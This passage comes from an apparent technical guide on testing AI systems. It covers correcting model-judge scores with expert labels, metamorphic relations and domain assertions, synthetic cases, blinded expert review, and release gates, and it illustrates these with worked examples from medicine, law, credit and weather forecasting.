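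Lee and colleagues worked out when Rogan–Gladen gives a better estimate than expert labels alone, assuming unlimited judged outputs. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right about 89% of the time if the system's true pass rate is 80%, and about 96% if the true pass rate is 95%. A system that is ready for release therefore needs a very accurate judge. None of the seven judges they tried on chatbot comparisons met the condition, although one did on an easier benchmark.

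Tuned PPI can also do worse than expert labels alone, despite early claims that it essentially never would. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that those claims hold for large samples, while testers use the method because they have few labels. Testers have to estimate the best weight from those same labels, and errors in that estimate add variance. For normally distributed scores, tuning helps only if the correlation between judge and experts exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.19 for n = 30 labels. Most useful judges exceed that threshold.

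Using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the interval tends to make the interval too narrow, which may be a more common problem. Mani and colleagues analyse a remedy in which testers split the labels in half, choose the weight on one half and estimate on the other, then swap the halves and average the results. With 30 labels, splitting raises the required correlation to about 0.28.

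Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose another way to cope with few labels. Their method estimates the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within ranges that the labels make plausible. On tests with toxic comments and unsafe replies, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. If the ranges are wrong, the method introduces a small bias, which the lower error may not justify when a release depends on a threshold.

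### When the labels come from a different system

Firms will want to reuse their labels on the next version of a system, which is safer with Rogan–Gladen than with PPI. Suppose the new version of the memo system is worse, with a true pass rate of 60%, but the judge still passes 97.5% of good memos and fails 50% of bad ones. The judge will then pass 78.5% of the new memos. PPI subtracts the old 8 points and gives 70.5%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 60%. Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen because it remains valid when the share of good outputs changes, provided the judge treats good and bad outputs as before.

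That condition can easily fail. Suppose instead that the new version's true pass rate is 80%, as before, but its bad memos are more persuasive and the judge catches only 30% of them. The judge passes 92% of all memos. PPI with the old labels gives an estimated pass rate of 84%, and Rogan–Gladen gives 88%, because dividing by J magnifies the error.

Fiedler found a severe case of this when comparing two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Rogan–Gladen, with one set of labels shared between the models, increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with an interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Tuned PPI with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its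 interval also missed the true difference.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system with its confidence interval, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between systems. Sharing one correction between systems can be unsafe even when their values of J are similar. On maths questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but using a shared correction still produced a clear difference between two models that were almost equally accurate.

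The safest course is to label a fresh random sample from each version, drawn from live traffic if the claim is about live use. If the firm can get only a few new labels, it can use them to check the old correction. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes testing whether the corrected judge's errors average zero on the new system's outputs. If they don't, the testers should recalibrate or stop claiming a particular pass rate. With a judge as erratic as the one for the memos, 30 new labels would measure the average error only to within about 12 points, so passing this check is weak evidence that the old correction still works.

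### Why high agreement does not make raw scores safe

Many teams check that a model judge agrees with a few experts, then run statistical tests on the judge's raw scores. Arawjo's simulations show that even when agreement is high, these tests can produce many false positives, reporting differences that do not exist. On five-point rating scales, false positives were most likely when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range often described as almost perfect. The false-positive rate returned to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the rate, but it was still about 37% in one case with a kappa of 0.81.

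A likely reason is that agreement measures combine random and systematic errors. Suppose a judge scores one group of outputs slightly too high. Random noise in its scores may hide this bias, but if the scores are otherwise accurate, the bias will look like a real difference in quality when the groups are tested.

Arawjo demonstrates this with 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo averaged the scores of six model judges from six providers and compared them with the raters' scores on 30 random essays per topic. The weighted kappa was 0.66, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. Yet the raw judge scores differed highly significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), mostly because the judges scored essays on one topic too high. After correction with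 PPI, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random choices of essays for the human labels, the corrected test reported a difference 5% of the time, as it should. Testing the human labels alone would have avoided the false finding just as well, but the correction made 30 human labels per topic as informative as about 47.

A biased judge can also hide a real improvement. In a constructed example, Arawjo gave a judge a preference for long answers and used it to test a prompt that made answers plainer and shorter. The raw scores showed no difference, although the new prompt was better by 1.5 points out of 25. Correcting the scores with 15 human labels per version gave an estimated gain of 1.4 points. The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.83, so the usual check of agreement would not have revealed the bias.

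Arawjo offers these rules of thumb:

- Correct the judge's scores however good the agreement looks.
- Aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which for pass-or-fail verdicts corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. With many judged outputs, this makes each expert label worth about one and a half.
- Below a ρ² of 0.2, or a kappa of about 0.4, discard the judge's scores and use the expert labels alone.

The memo judge falls between these limits, with a ρ² of 0.34 and a kappa of 0.56, close to the *LexRubric* judge's 0.59. Whether 45 extra effective labels justify setting up a judge depends on what the lawyers charge.

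If the judge and the lawyers agreed on every memo in a small sample of 30, the formula would treat the judge as flawless and add no uncertainty for errors the sample may have missed. To correct for this, Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases to the labelled sample, one wrong pass and one wrong fail, and disclosing them.

### Choosing which outputs experts should label

If the experts label outputs chosen because the judge failed them or users complained about them, the correction measures the judge's errors on unusual cases. Suppose the lawyers label 50 memos that the judge passed and 50 that it failed. At the error rates in the table, they would find about 6 wrong passes and 8 wrong fails. The judge would look slightly too strict, and PPI would raise its 90% to about 93% instead of lowering it to 82%.

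Weighting the two groups by their real sizes, as in any stratified sample, lowers the estimate to about 81%. But the interval would be about 8 points either side, no narrower than with 100 random labels and no judge. Most of the uncertainty is about the memos the judge passed, and only half of the lawyers' labels were for those memos.

Shen and colleagues instead divided outputs into equal groups by the judge's confidence and labelled more of the uncertain ones. Together with their limits on the judge's error rates, this reduced the squared error by up to about 30%, roughly the same reduction as 40% more labels would give. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses a second model to predict which outputs will be most informative to label, and reports up to 28% lower squared error than random selection with 70 labels. Both figures are maximums,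 and typical gains will be smaller.

Labels chosen for one purpose may not suit another. *Metric Match* (2026) selects texts for people to label so that the judge's measured relationship with human scores is close to what labelling every text would show. That helps a team choose a judge, but a team estimating a pass rate needs labels on a representative sample of the system's outputs. Simple random sampling works reasonably well for both and is hard to get wrong, so it is a sensible default for a team without a statistician.

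### Keeping tuning and validation apart

Before using a judge, a team usually improves the judge's prompt by comparing its verdicts with some expert labels. Those labels can't then measure the judge's errors fairly. Suppose the firm edits the prompt until the judge disagrees with the lawyers on only two of the 100 labelled memos, one wrong pass and one wrong fail. The two errors cancel, so the measured bias is zero and the correction subtracts nothing. On the other 1,000 memos, which nobody used for tuning, the judge passes 87% although only 80% are good. The PPI estimate is therefore 87%, with an interval from about 84% to 90%. The firm would conclude that the system is well above 80%, and might well approve it against the 85% requirement.

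Arawjo counts even informal changes, such as reading a few disagreements and rewording the prompt, as tuning. The firm should therefore hold back a random part of its labels for the correction, as it would hold back a test set when developing criteria. With only 100 labels, setting aside 40 for tuning leaves 60 for the correction and widens the interval by more than a quarter.

When a program trains the judge automatically, every expert label can be used both to train it and to measure its errors. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide the labels into several parts, train a model on all but one part, measure its errors on the part left out, and repeat until every part has been left out once. They found that this consistently gave more precise results than setting some labels aside for training. It does not help when a person edits the judge's prompt, because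 that person cannot forget the labels they have already read.

Changing the prompt also changes the judge's errors. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the marked examples in a judge's prompt on two sets of questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge became more lenient, but a similar majority of rejections did not make it stricter. A team that adds a few good example memos to the prompt could therefore raise its system's score without noticing. After any change to the prompt or the underlying model, the team has to rerun the judge on the labelled sample and recalculate the correction. This takes no expert time, as long as the team made the change without looking at that sample.

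## Testing when no reference answer exists

The corrections for model judges need at least a few dozen expert labels. Sometimes nobody can supply even one label, as with loan applicants a bank turned down. In other cases, such as a new 30-year mortgage, the answer may not be known for years. Testers can still check whether outputs obey rules that experts know, how they change when the inputs change, whether another system agrees with them, and whether experts find them plausible. They can also build artificial cases with known answers.

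Most of these ideas are old. The *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems* (2021) covered 90 papers and sorted their methods into trials, simulation, tests of the model alone, and expert opinion.

### Domain assertions

A domain assertion is a rule from expert knowledge that every correct output, or batch of outputs, must satisfy. Once an expert supplies the rule, a program can check any number of outputs against it, including live outputs after release.

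Some rules are absolute. Rainfall cannot be negative, yet *WP-MIP* (2026), a project that compares AI and physics-based weather models, cites AI forecasts of negative rainfall. In accounting, assets must equal liabilities plus equity. If a system reads a company's accounts and reports assets of €900 million, liabilities of €600 million and equity of €350 million, at least one figure is wrong, unless the mistake is in the accounts themselves. But if the system mistakes thousands for millions, every figure is 1,000 times too large and the reported figures still balance.

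Other rules apply to a batch of outputs, and a violation suggests an error but doesn't prove one. If the head-scan system normally flags about 38 of the hospital's 200 daily scans and one day flags three, something has probably gone wrong, even if no single answer looks odd. The check cannot detect a day on which the system flags 38 scans but they are the wrong ones.

Even laws of physics need a scope and a tolerance before they can serve as tests. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) proposes nine measures of whether AI weather forecasts are physically realistic. The simplest checks that the total mass of dry air stays constant over a ten-day forecast, as it does in the real atmosphere. A program calculates the mass at each step, fits a straight line and reports the drift per day, which should be close to zero. The amount of water vapour does change, so the program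 compares its trend with that in reference data. Another measure uses the rule that large-scale winds roughly follow pressure differences. It leaves out the band within 10 degrees of the equator, where the rule fails, and allows forecasts to depart from the rule as much as the real atmosphere does.

Most of these models were trained on ERA5, which is also the main reference data, so a model that had copied ERA5's flaws would look sound. Kasteleyn and colleagues therefore repeat the checks with a second reference.

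Developers can also force a model to obey a rule. *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (Sha, Schreck and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI weather models often break conservation laws, and adds corrections that make forecasts obey them. After such a correction, passing the conservation check is no longer evidence that the model has learned any physics, and it doesn't show that the forecast puts a storm in the right place.

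An assertion can also be wrong because the expert knowledge behind it is wrong. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) gave four AI weather models perfect data for one variable, such as temperature, partway through a 60-day forecast. It then checked whether the models corrected their other variables to match. Two did so sensibly even in the tropics, where scientists had assumed for decades that such corrections mostly fail. An assertion based on this assumption would have marked down the two better models.

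### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. If f is the system and x and x′ are two inputs, it has the form:

if x and x′ are related in a stated way, then f(x) and f(x′) must be related in a stated way

The expert supplies the relation, which states how a given change to the input should affect the output. Testers make that change to an ordinary input, run the system on both versions, and check whether the two outputs fit the relation. They don't need to know the right output for either version.

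Suppose a bank uses one system to score loan applicants, with a higher score for safer borrowers, and another to summarise loan contracts in euros. The bank's credit experts say that raising a debt with all else fixed should never improve the score, and that changing the currency label should change only the converted amount. With invented exchange rates of €0.90 to the dollar and €1.15 to the pound, a test might give:

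| Change to the input | Output before | Output after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt rises from €10,000 to €15,000 | Score of 640 | Score of 655 | Violation |
| "$50,000" becomes "£50,000" | €45,000 at 6% interest | €57,500 at 6% interest | Pass |

Nobody knows this applicant's correct score, but 640 and 655 cannot both be right. The currency test would expose a system that ignores the label or changes the interest rate because it associates pounds with British loans.

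To test the debt relation more thoroughly, testers can use the procedure in *Talking Trees* (2025), which takes each case and moves one input from its lowest to its highest value while the others stay fixed. However, if the system also receives the ratio of debt to income, the testers have to recalculate it, or they will be testing an applicant who could not exist. The experts should apply the currency relation only to facts copied from the contract, because if the summary includes a risk rating, a larger loan may need a different one.

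In regulated credit scoring, a model's estimate of risk must not fall when a debt rises. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, explains that a model that violates this relation is inadmissible however accurate its predictions are, and that the relation must hold for every possible input. No finite set of tests can establish that, but developers can build the relation into the model. For example, a model that adds up debts with non-negative weights cannot violate it. Building it in seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) reports a loss in AUC of 0.2%, 0.3% and 1.1% on three credit datasets, although the predicted probabilities worsened more than the ranking.

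### How a system can pass and still be wrong

Relations compare outputs with each other, so they cannot detect an error that affects both outputs in the same way. A system that gave every applicant a score of 650 would satisfy the debt relation. A system that read every loan as ten times its real size would convert $50,000 to €450,000 and £50,000 to €575,000, change nothing else, and pass the currency test. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) similarly points out that a credit score can always move in the right direction and still be badly calibrated or have higher error rates for some groups of people.

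Relations are useful for testing tax software because correct returns are hard to obtain. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to privacy law and the time experts need to work out each answer. In *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025) had language models write US tax software and tested it with relations based on the law. For example, a blind taxpayer must not owe more than an otherwise identical taxpayer who can see, and someone who earns more must not owe less.

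A program that taxed all income at 12% would satisfy the income relation but charge someone with $20,000 of income $2,400. The correct tax in their example is $2,168, because the law taxes the first $11,600 at 10% and only the income above that at 12%.

Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues therefore added relations about rates of change. In one test, the tax rate rises from 12% to 22% at an income of $40,525. The tax should grow by 12 cents per extra dollar between $35,000 and $40,525, and by an average of nearly 18 cents between $35,000 and $48,000. The test requires the second rate to be higher than the first, so the flat tax fails, but a program with its threshold $400 too low would still pass.

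The stronger relations improved the software. In the hardest of six scenarios, on pension withdrawals, the researchers compared the programs with a reference program they had written by hand. They generated each program ten times, and the table shows the share of test cases that the worst of the ten passed.

| Model that wrote the software | No relations | Simple relations | Rates of change |
|---|---|---|---|
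| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 83% | 88% |

Both models are now old. A language model generated the test cases from the tax rules, and the researchers checked only some of them. Even with the strongest relations, the worst GPT-4o program failed 12% of the reference tests.

### Faults found and false alarms

The largest recent study of metamorphic relations used general language tasks. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier papers and ran 36 of them on three language models, in about 561,000 tests. The models violated the relations in 18% of tests. The researchers checked over 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults.

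Many of the false alarms came from faulty changes to the test inputs. One relation holds that a small misspelling should not change the answer to a question, but the program that added the misspellings turned "capital" into "apitpul". *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. A team should therefore check a sample of violations for each relation, and drop or repair the relations that mostly raise false alarms.

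Cho and colleagues also had reference answers for the original inputs, so they could count the wrong answers that the relations missed. The original answer was wrong in about 37% of tests. The relation still held in nearly three-quarters of these (about 27% of all tests), usually because the system gave a similar wrong answer to both versions. In 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed, which often pointed to a fault in the answer to the changed input.

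Relations from a specialist field can be more precise. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, tested three models that predict heart disease on 61 patients. The models had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, but violated most of the relations often:

| Change to the patient's record | Predicted risk should | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
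| Age up 5 years | Not fall | 0% | 33% | 39% |
| Blood pressure up 15 mmHg | Not fall | 67% | 31% | 49% |
| Cholesterol up 30 mg/dl | Not fall | 80% | 46% | 30% |
| ST depression up 1 (a sign of strain on a heart trace) | Not fall | 87% | 77% | 77% |
| Sex swapped | Stay the same | 87% | 64% | 28% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models can rank patients well while contradicting medical knowledge. Another possible explanation is that the outcome labels were reversed. The original version of this public dataset records heart disease in 139 of 303 patients (46%), but the paper gives a positive rate of 54.5%. A model trained on reversed labels would predict health instead of disease, so its "risk" would fall as the signs got worse. The AUC would still look good because the test labels would be reversed too. If the labels were reversed, the relations exposed a serious fault in the data that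 the AUC could not.

The last relation is itself doubtful. Heart disease is more common in men than in women of the same age, so a model may be right to take sex into account. For their larger study, the researchers plan to have two or three intensive-care physicians review each relation and to revise or drop any with less than 80% agreement, but nobody had yet done this for the pilot. Researchers should not leave this review to a language model, because in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025), human experts raised more concerns than ChatGPT did about whether proposed relations were correct.

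Wu and colleagues also planted a fault by reversing the sign of every blood pressure reading and retraining the models. The AUC changed by at most 0.007, while the violation rate for blood pressure fell by 31 to 67 percentage points, to zero. The rate fell because the test never ran, since a filter excluded patients with blood pressure outside 80 to 220 mmHg and every reading was now negative. The filter had caught the fault by acting as a simple domain assertion, so the drop is not evidence that the relation can detect it.

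Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, screen each relation before using it. The relation must have a basis in physics or in how the software works, its preconditions must hold, the changed input must still make physical sense, and the tolerance must be larger than the error in the measurement itself. They tested a model that predicts how a fluid flows past a cylinder. If testers reflect the channel, the predicted flow should be reflected too, but only if the channel is symmetrical. In the test data the cylinder was 7.2 mm off-centre, so a failure there could not be blamed on the model alone. The researchers then built symmetrical channels, and the model failed all 18 tests, although its typical one-step error on ordinary data was only about 2%. (These channels contained no cylinder, so they were unlike the training data.)

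They also planted ten faults to see what each relation could detect. The check on conservation of mass detected faults in the boundaries and in the scaling of the data, while the mirror test detected faults in the physical inputs and in the connections between grid points. A third check, that renumbering the grid points should change nothing, detected none of the ten. A team with several relations can also plant faults, and may find that some relations detect nothing the others miss.

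### Comparison with a second system

Testers can run another system, or the method that the new system will replace, on the same inputs and examine where the two disagree. On a yes-or-no question, each disagreement means that exactly one of them is wrong. The expert checks that both are answering the same question and, where possible, decides which is right.

The comparison cannot find errors that both systems make. Suppose two systems are each wrong on 500 of 10,000 cases:

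| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems wrong | 25 | 400 |
| Disagreements | 950 | 200 |
| Agreement | 90.5% | 98% |
| System A's errors among the disagreements | 475 of 500 | 100 of 500 |

Systems that make the same errors agree more often, so a team that treats agreement as a sign of quality would be most confident when comparing the systems is least likely to reveal those errors.

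Models with different designs can still make the same errors. The three heart-disease models use different methods, but they learned from the same records, and all three violated the ST depression relation in at least 77% of cases. Comparing their outputs would have missed most of these violations. An older method based on other principles is usually a better comparison, though it may not be fully independent either. For example, AI weather models learn from ERA5, which is partly produced by traditional simulations.

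The older method also makes mistakes, and a better system will disagree with it wherever it corrects one. Testers should therefore not require a minimum level of agreement with the older method for acceptance. They can use the disagreements to choose which cases to show the experts.

### Synthetic cases and simulation

Testers can also start from the answer and build the input. For the cargo-deck system, they might use 3D software to draw a deck that is exactly 34% free, then add fog, shadow, or containers the same colour as the floor. The domain expert describes realistic layouts and says which conditions matter. Such tests can find errors in conditions that are rare or dangerous in reality, but not in conditions that nobody thought to draw. Because testers change only one thing at a time, they can also isolate the cause of an error.

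The drawn images may also be easier or harder than real photographs. If the team has even a few real cases with reference answers, it can check this by drawing copies of them. The deck system was right on 35 of 42 real photographs. If it were right on 41 of the 42 copies, the drawings would be too easy, and success on other drawings would be weak evidence about real decks. As a compromise, testers can edit real photographs. If they add a container that covers another 5% of the deck, the estimate of free space should fall by about five percentage points, even if nobody knows how much space was free before.

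A simulation extends the idea to events that unfold over time, such as a patient's illness or a borrower's finances. It contains its builders' assumptions about how the world works, so it cannot reveal errors in any assumptions that the system's developers share.

Tan's credit model is an example of how much can carry over from artificial data. Its design guarantees that the risk score never falls when a debt rises. In a companion study on synthetic data, Tan found no violations, and the constraint reduced the AUC by less than 0.0017. The guarantee is mathematical, so it also holds for real borrowers. The model's learned features were less reliably useful. Tan trained on mortgages from a boom and tested on mortgages from the financial crisis, between which default rates differed sevenfold, and the features helped or hurt depending on the random numbers used in training. They became reliably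 useful only after Tan let economic data control how the model summarised each borrower's history.

When the outcomes of new cases will take years to arrive, testers usually use old cases whose outcomes are known, like these mortgages. They should include periods unlike the one the system learned from, because a test confined to the boom would have hidden the problem.

### Expert review of plausibility

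Experts may recognise that an answer must be wrong even when they don't know the right one. An informal look at some outputs is poor evidence, because fluent writing or prejudice against machines may sway the experts' judgement. In a structured review, experts assess the system's outputs mixed with human work in the same format, without being told which is which. *WP-MIP* plans blinded evaluations of this kind, in which working meteorologists will assess rainfall forecasts.

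Before the review, the experts agree on a list of violations that would make an output unacceptable. They may abstain, because some verdicts would be guesses if they had to choose between "plausible" and "implausible". The results should list abstentions separately, because an output that nobody could judge has not passed.

Suppose experts review 60 treatment plans from a system, 60 from doctors, and 20 in which the testers have planted an error. They reject nine of the system's plans and six of the doctors', a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they reject only ten of the 20 plans with planted errors. Reviewers who miss half the known errors have probably missed some of the system's too, so the similar rejection rates are weak evidence that its plans are as safe as the doctors'.

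Plausibility is a low standard. Forecasts of rain and of no rain for tomorrow may both be plausible, but one of them will be wrong.

### A proposal for digital twins of patients

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular patient that doctors update as new data arrive. They might use it to predict how the patient would fare under a different treatment. Nobody can check that prediction directly, because doctors see only the outcome of the treatment the patient actually received. *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (Farzi, Kipps and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to evaluate such predictions. The method is only a proposal, and the paper's worked example uses invented results.

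The evaluators first write down the exact claim, the checks it must pass and the thresholds, which they may not adjust later. The twin then has to reproduce what happened to patients under the treatment they did receive. This is necessary but proves little about the other treatment, so the evaluators add three kinds of evidence, each with a limited role:

- Data from real patients can show how treatments compare on average, if the treated and untreated patients are similar enough.
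- A simulator can give the same virtual patient both treatments, but a twin that matches it has only been shown to agree with that simulator.
- Clinicians and medical guidelines can reject an impossible prediction, but cannot confirm a possible one.

The claim fails if any mandatory check has a confirmed failure. If none fails but at least one remains unresolved, the verdict is "Indeterminate". A pass means the available evidence supports the claim under the stated assumptions.

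In the invented example, a twin predicts that statins lower the average five-year risk of dementia by five percentage points. The estimate from real-world evidence is four to six points, which matches the prediction. The claim can pass if every other check succeeds. But if the evaluators cannot justify the assumption that patients who took statins were comparable with those who did not, the claim is Indeterminate despite the match.

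A claim about one patient is harder to support than a claim about an average. Suppose 20 of 100 patients would fall ill without a drug and 15 with it. The drug may prevent five cases and cause none, or prevent 15 and cause ten. The averages are the same either way, so evaluators could not tell from them, even with perfect data, whether the drug would help or harm a particular patient. Farzi and colleagues would call a claim about that patient Indeterminate unless the evaluators could defend further assumptions.

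They also warn that if the simulator and the clinical guidelines both rely on the patients used to test the twin, agreement among all three does not count as three separate confirmations. Evaluators should remove or vary each shared source and see whether the verdict changes.

Nobody has yet measured how often this procedure would pass a bad twin or reject a good one. Farzi and colleagues suggest measuring these rates with simulations, comparisons with randomised trials, and reviews in which clinicians look for planted errors. They also expect many claims to be Indeterminate, since a single unresolved check is enough for that result. A hospital could then collect more evidence or narrow the claim, for example to the average effect among patients with similar histories.

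## Deciding on release and checking correctness afterwards

The hospital decided before the test what it would do with each result, so most of the release decision should follow from the results. Its main requirement is that the lower end of the 95% interval for recall be at least 95%. Suppose it tests the system on 800 urgent scans.

| Urgent scans missed | Wilson interval for recall | Does recall meet the requirement? | Decision |
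|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96.2% to 98.4% | Yes | Release, if the other limits hold |
| 40 | 93.3% to 96.3% | The test cannot tell | Hold back and run a larger test |
| 70 | 89.1% to 93.0% | No | Refuse |

*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision systems before release, calls a result between pass and fail "inconclusive" and treats it as a sign that the test was too small. The label is useful because supporters of a system tend to read such a result as a near pass. The hospital should run the second test on new scans and choose its size in advance.

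Any decision based on a sample will sometimes be wrong. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, calls the decision procedure a validation gate, and calls a gate statistically sound at level δ if:

Pr(accept | the system does not meet the requirement) ≤ δ

For the hospital's recall requirement, δ is about 2.5%. The definition doesn't limit how often a gate rejects systems that meet the requirement, so a gate that rejected every system would count as sound.

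### Four possible decisions

Besides releasing or refusing a system, an organisation can restrict its scope or release it with human review. The hospital planned a restriction in writing. If the system failed only for patients over 80, staff would move those patients to the front of the queue. The law firm could use human review. It required 85% of memos to pass the rubric, and its estimate of how many do ranged from 75% to 89%. It therefore can't send the memos straight to clients, but lawyers could use them as drafts.

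Changing how a system presents its output may also help. In an example from *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025), a hospital committee asked for a local test on 500 CT scans and replaced an alarm on every image slice with a short list of the most suspicious areas.

A silent deployment can come between the test and the release. The system runs on live cases, but the people making decisions don't see its output. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that Great Ormond Street Hospital in London did this for six months in 2024 with a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. The model ran on 1,052 admissions, and the hospital compared its predictions with the actual lengths of stay.

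*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) explains that a silent deployment shows local accuracy and the likely number of alerts, but not whether care improves once people act on the alerts. According to the paper, a hospital might recalibrate the model, change its threshold or defer its introduction after a silent run, and might restrict, pause or decommission the system once it is live.

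*Construction and application of high‐quality development model for public hospitals* describes a stricter sequence for imaging tools. The hospital tested them on 10,000 past cases, then had the AI and a radiologist read new cases independently for three months. It deployed the tools only after the two agreed on more than 90% of cases, and it audits performance monthly. If most scans are normal, however, agreement is as weak a criterion as accuracy was for the fraud filter.

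### Who signs and what goes in the record

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends settling who may authorise, monitor, modify, pause or withdraw a system, and what the stop rules are. In the invented hospital, the sign-off could be split so that nobody has to vouch for something they cannot judge. The head of radiology would sign that the criterion still matches what her department needs and that she accepts the reference answers. The person who ran the test would sign that it followed the plan. The medical director would sign the release itself and accept the remaining risk.

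The record has to identify exactly what these people approved. PACS-AI, an open platform for running imaging AI in hospitals, shows clinicians a model's output only once the model has a versioned label. According to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), the label lists the intended use, eligible patients, overall and subgroup performance, known failures and the date of the last revalidation. The platform also logs every input and output with the time, the model version and what the clinician did.

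*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the company Scale AI for deciding whether an AI agent is fit to deploy. The method separates measurements from assumptions, such as how often human reviewers will be right, so if an assumption turns out to be wrong, the organisation can recalculate without repeating the test.

The record should include failed tests too. Suppose a system that falls just short of the requirement has a 2.5% chance of passing any one test by luck. It has a 12% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests, and someone who saw only the test it passed would be misled.

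### What a demonstration leaves out

Many systems are first approved on the basis of a demonstration. In July 2026, *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much a demonstration proves in finance. The study covered six tasks: extracting fields from fund documents, screening names against a list, reconciling balances, classifying clients under EU rules, summarising filings, and comparing filings. Four language models did each task in three set-ups. In the plain set-up, the model only performed the task. In the governed set-up, it also had to cite a source passage, state its confidence in each answer, and decline to answer where the document gave no answer. The self-checking set-up added a second pass in which the model reviewed its own work.

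That made 72 configurations, and Ahuja ran each three times. To pass the demonstration, a configuration had to get everything right in one run on one case. The production bar had four criteria:

| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 99% of output elements are right, across all cases and repeats |
| Reproducibility | The same input gives the same output every time |
| Groundedness | At least 95% of cited passages occur in the source document |
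| Detectability | Stated confidence separates right from wrong elements with an AUC of at least 0.70 |

Of the 72 configurations, 57 passed the demonstration and 32 met the production bar. Accuracy was a problem for 22 of the 25 that passed only the demonstration, but the only problem for just two. The other three failed only because repeated runs gave different answers, which a single run cannot reveal.

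Chance explains much of the gap. A tool that gets each field right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will complete a 12-field document without a mistake 54% of the time. It will therefore probably pass a demonstration, although it makes five times as many errors as the production standard allows. One of Ahuja's models did little better than chance at judging whether a set of accounts reconciled, and was right even less often about the size of the discrepancy. It could easily have looked competent in a demonstration that tested only the yes-or-no question.

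### Review burden

A system that does not meet the production bar may still be useful if people can find its errors with little effort. Ahuja measures this by the review burden, the share of outputs a person must check to keep the remaining errors below an agreed level, here 1% of all elements. The reviewer starts with the system's least confident answers and stops at a cut-off. Ahuja set the cut-off on half the cases and applied it to the other half, because a firm has to choose its cut-off before it sees new work.

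| Set-up | Review burden on new cases | Lowest burden with hindsight | Configurations that stayed within the 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 38% | 20 of 20 |
| Governed | 49% | 40% | 17 of 20 |
| Self-checking | 44% | 47% | 16 of 20 |

The plain set-up doesn't state its confidence, so reviewers can't tell what to skip and must check everything. Adding citations and stated confidence roughly halves their work. Self-checking reduces it a little further, but takes nearly twice as long as the governed set-up and 2.3 times as long as the plain one.

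In the study's own figures, the governed set-up exceeded the error tolerance in three of 20 configurations, only one fewer than self-checking. This contradicts Ahuja's claim that only self-checking exceeds it. The 44% is also suspiciously low. It is below the 47% that self-checking needed even with hindsight, which suggests that some cut-offs let reviewers skip too much. A firm that relies on the 49% figure should likewise check a sample of the skipped answers, since it cannot know in advance whether its own configuration will exceed the tolerance.

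The study has one author, and its bar for production use reflects one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs. Four of the six workflows used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones, so the tools would probably do worse in practice. The comparisons between set-ups also use only a few configurations.

The study also had an error that its automated checks could not detect. The answer key for one classification case said that a client met the size thresholds when the client met none of them. Two models lost marks for the right answer, while a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. Ahuja found the error only by investigating an implausible result.

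Chatrath and colleagues found that two systems with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. They ran 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and answers below a cut-off went to a person. The reliability of the agent and reviewer together is:

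reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

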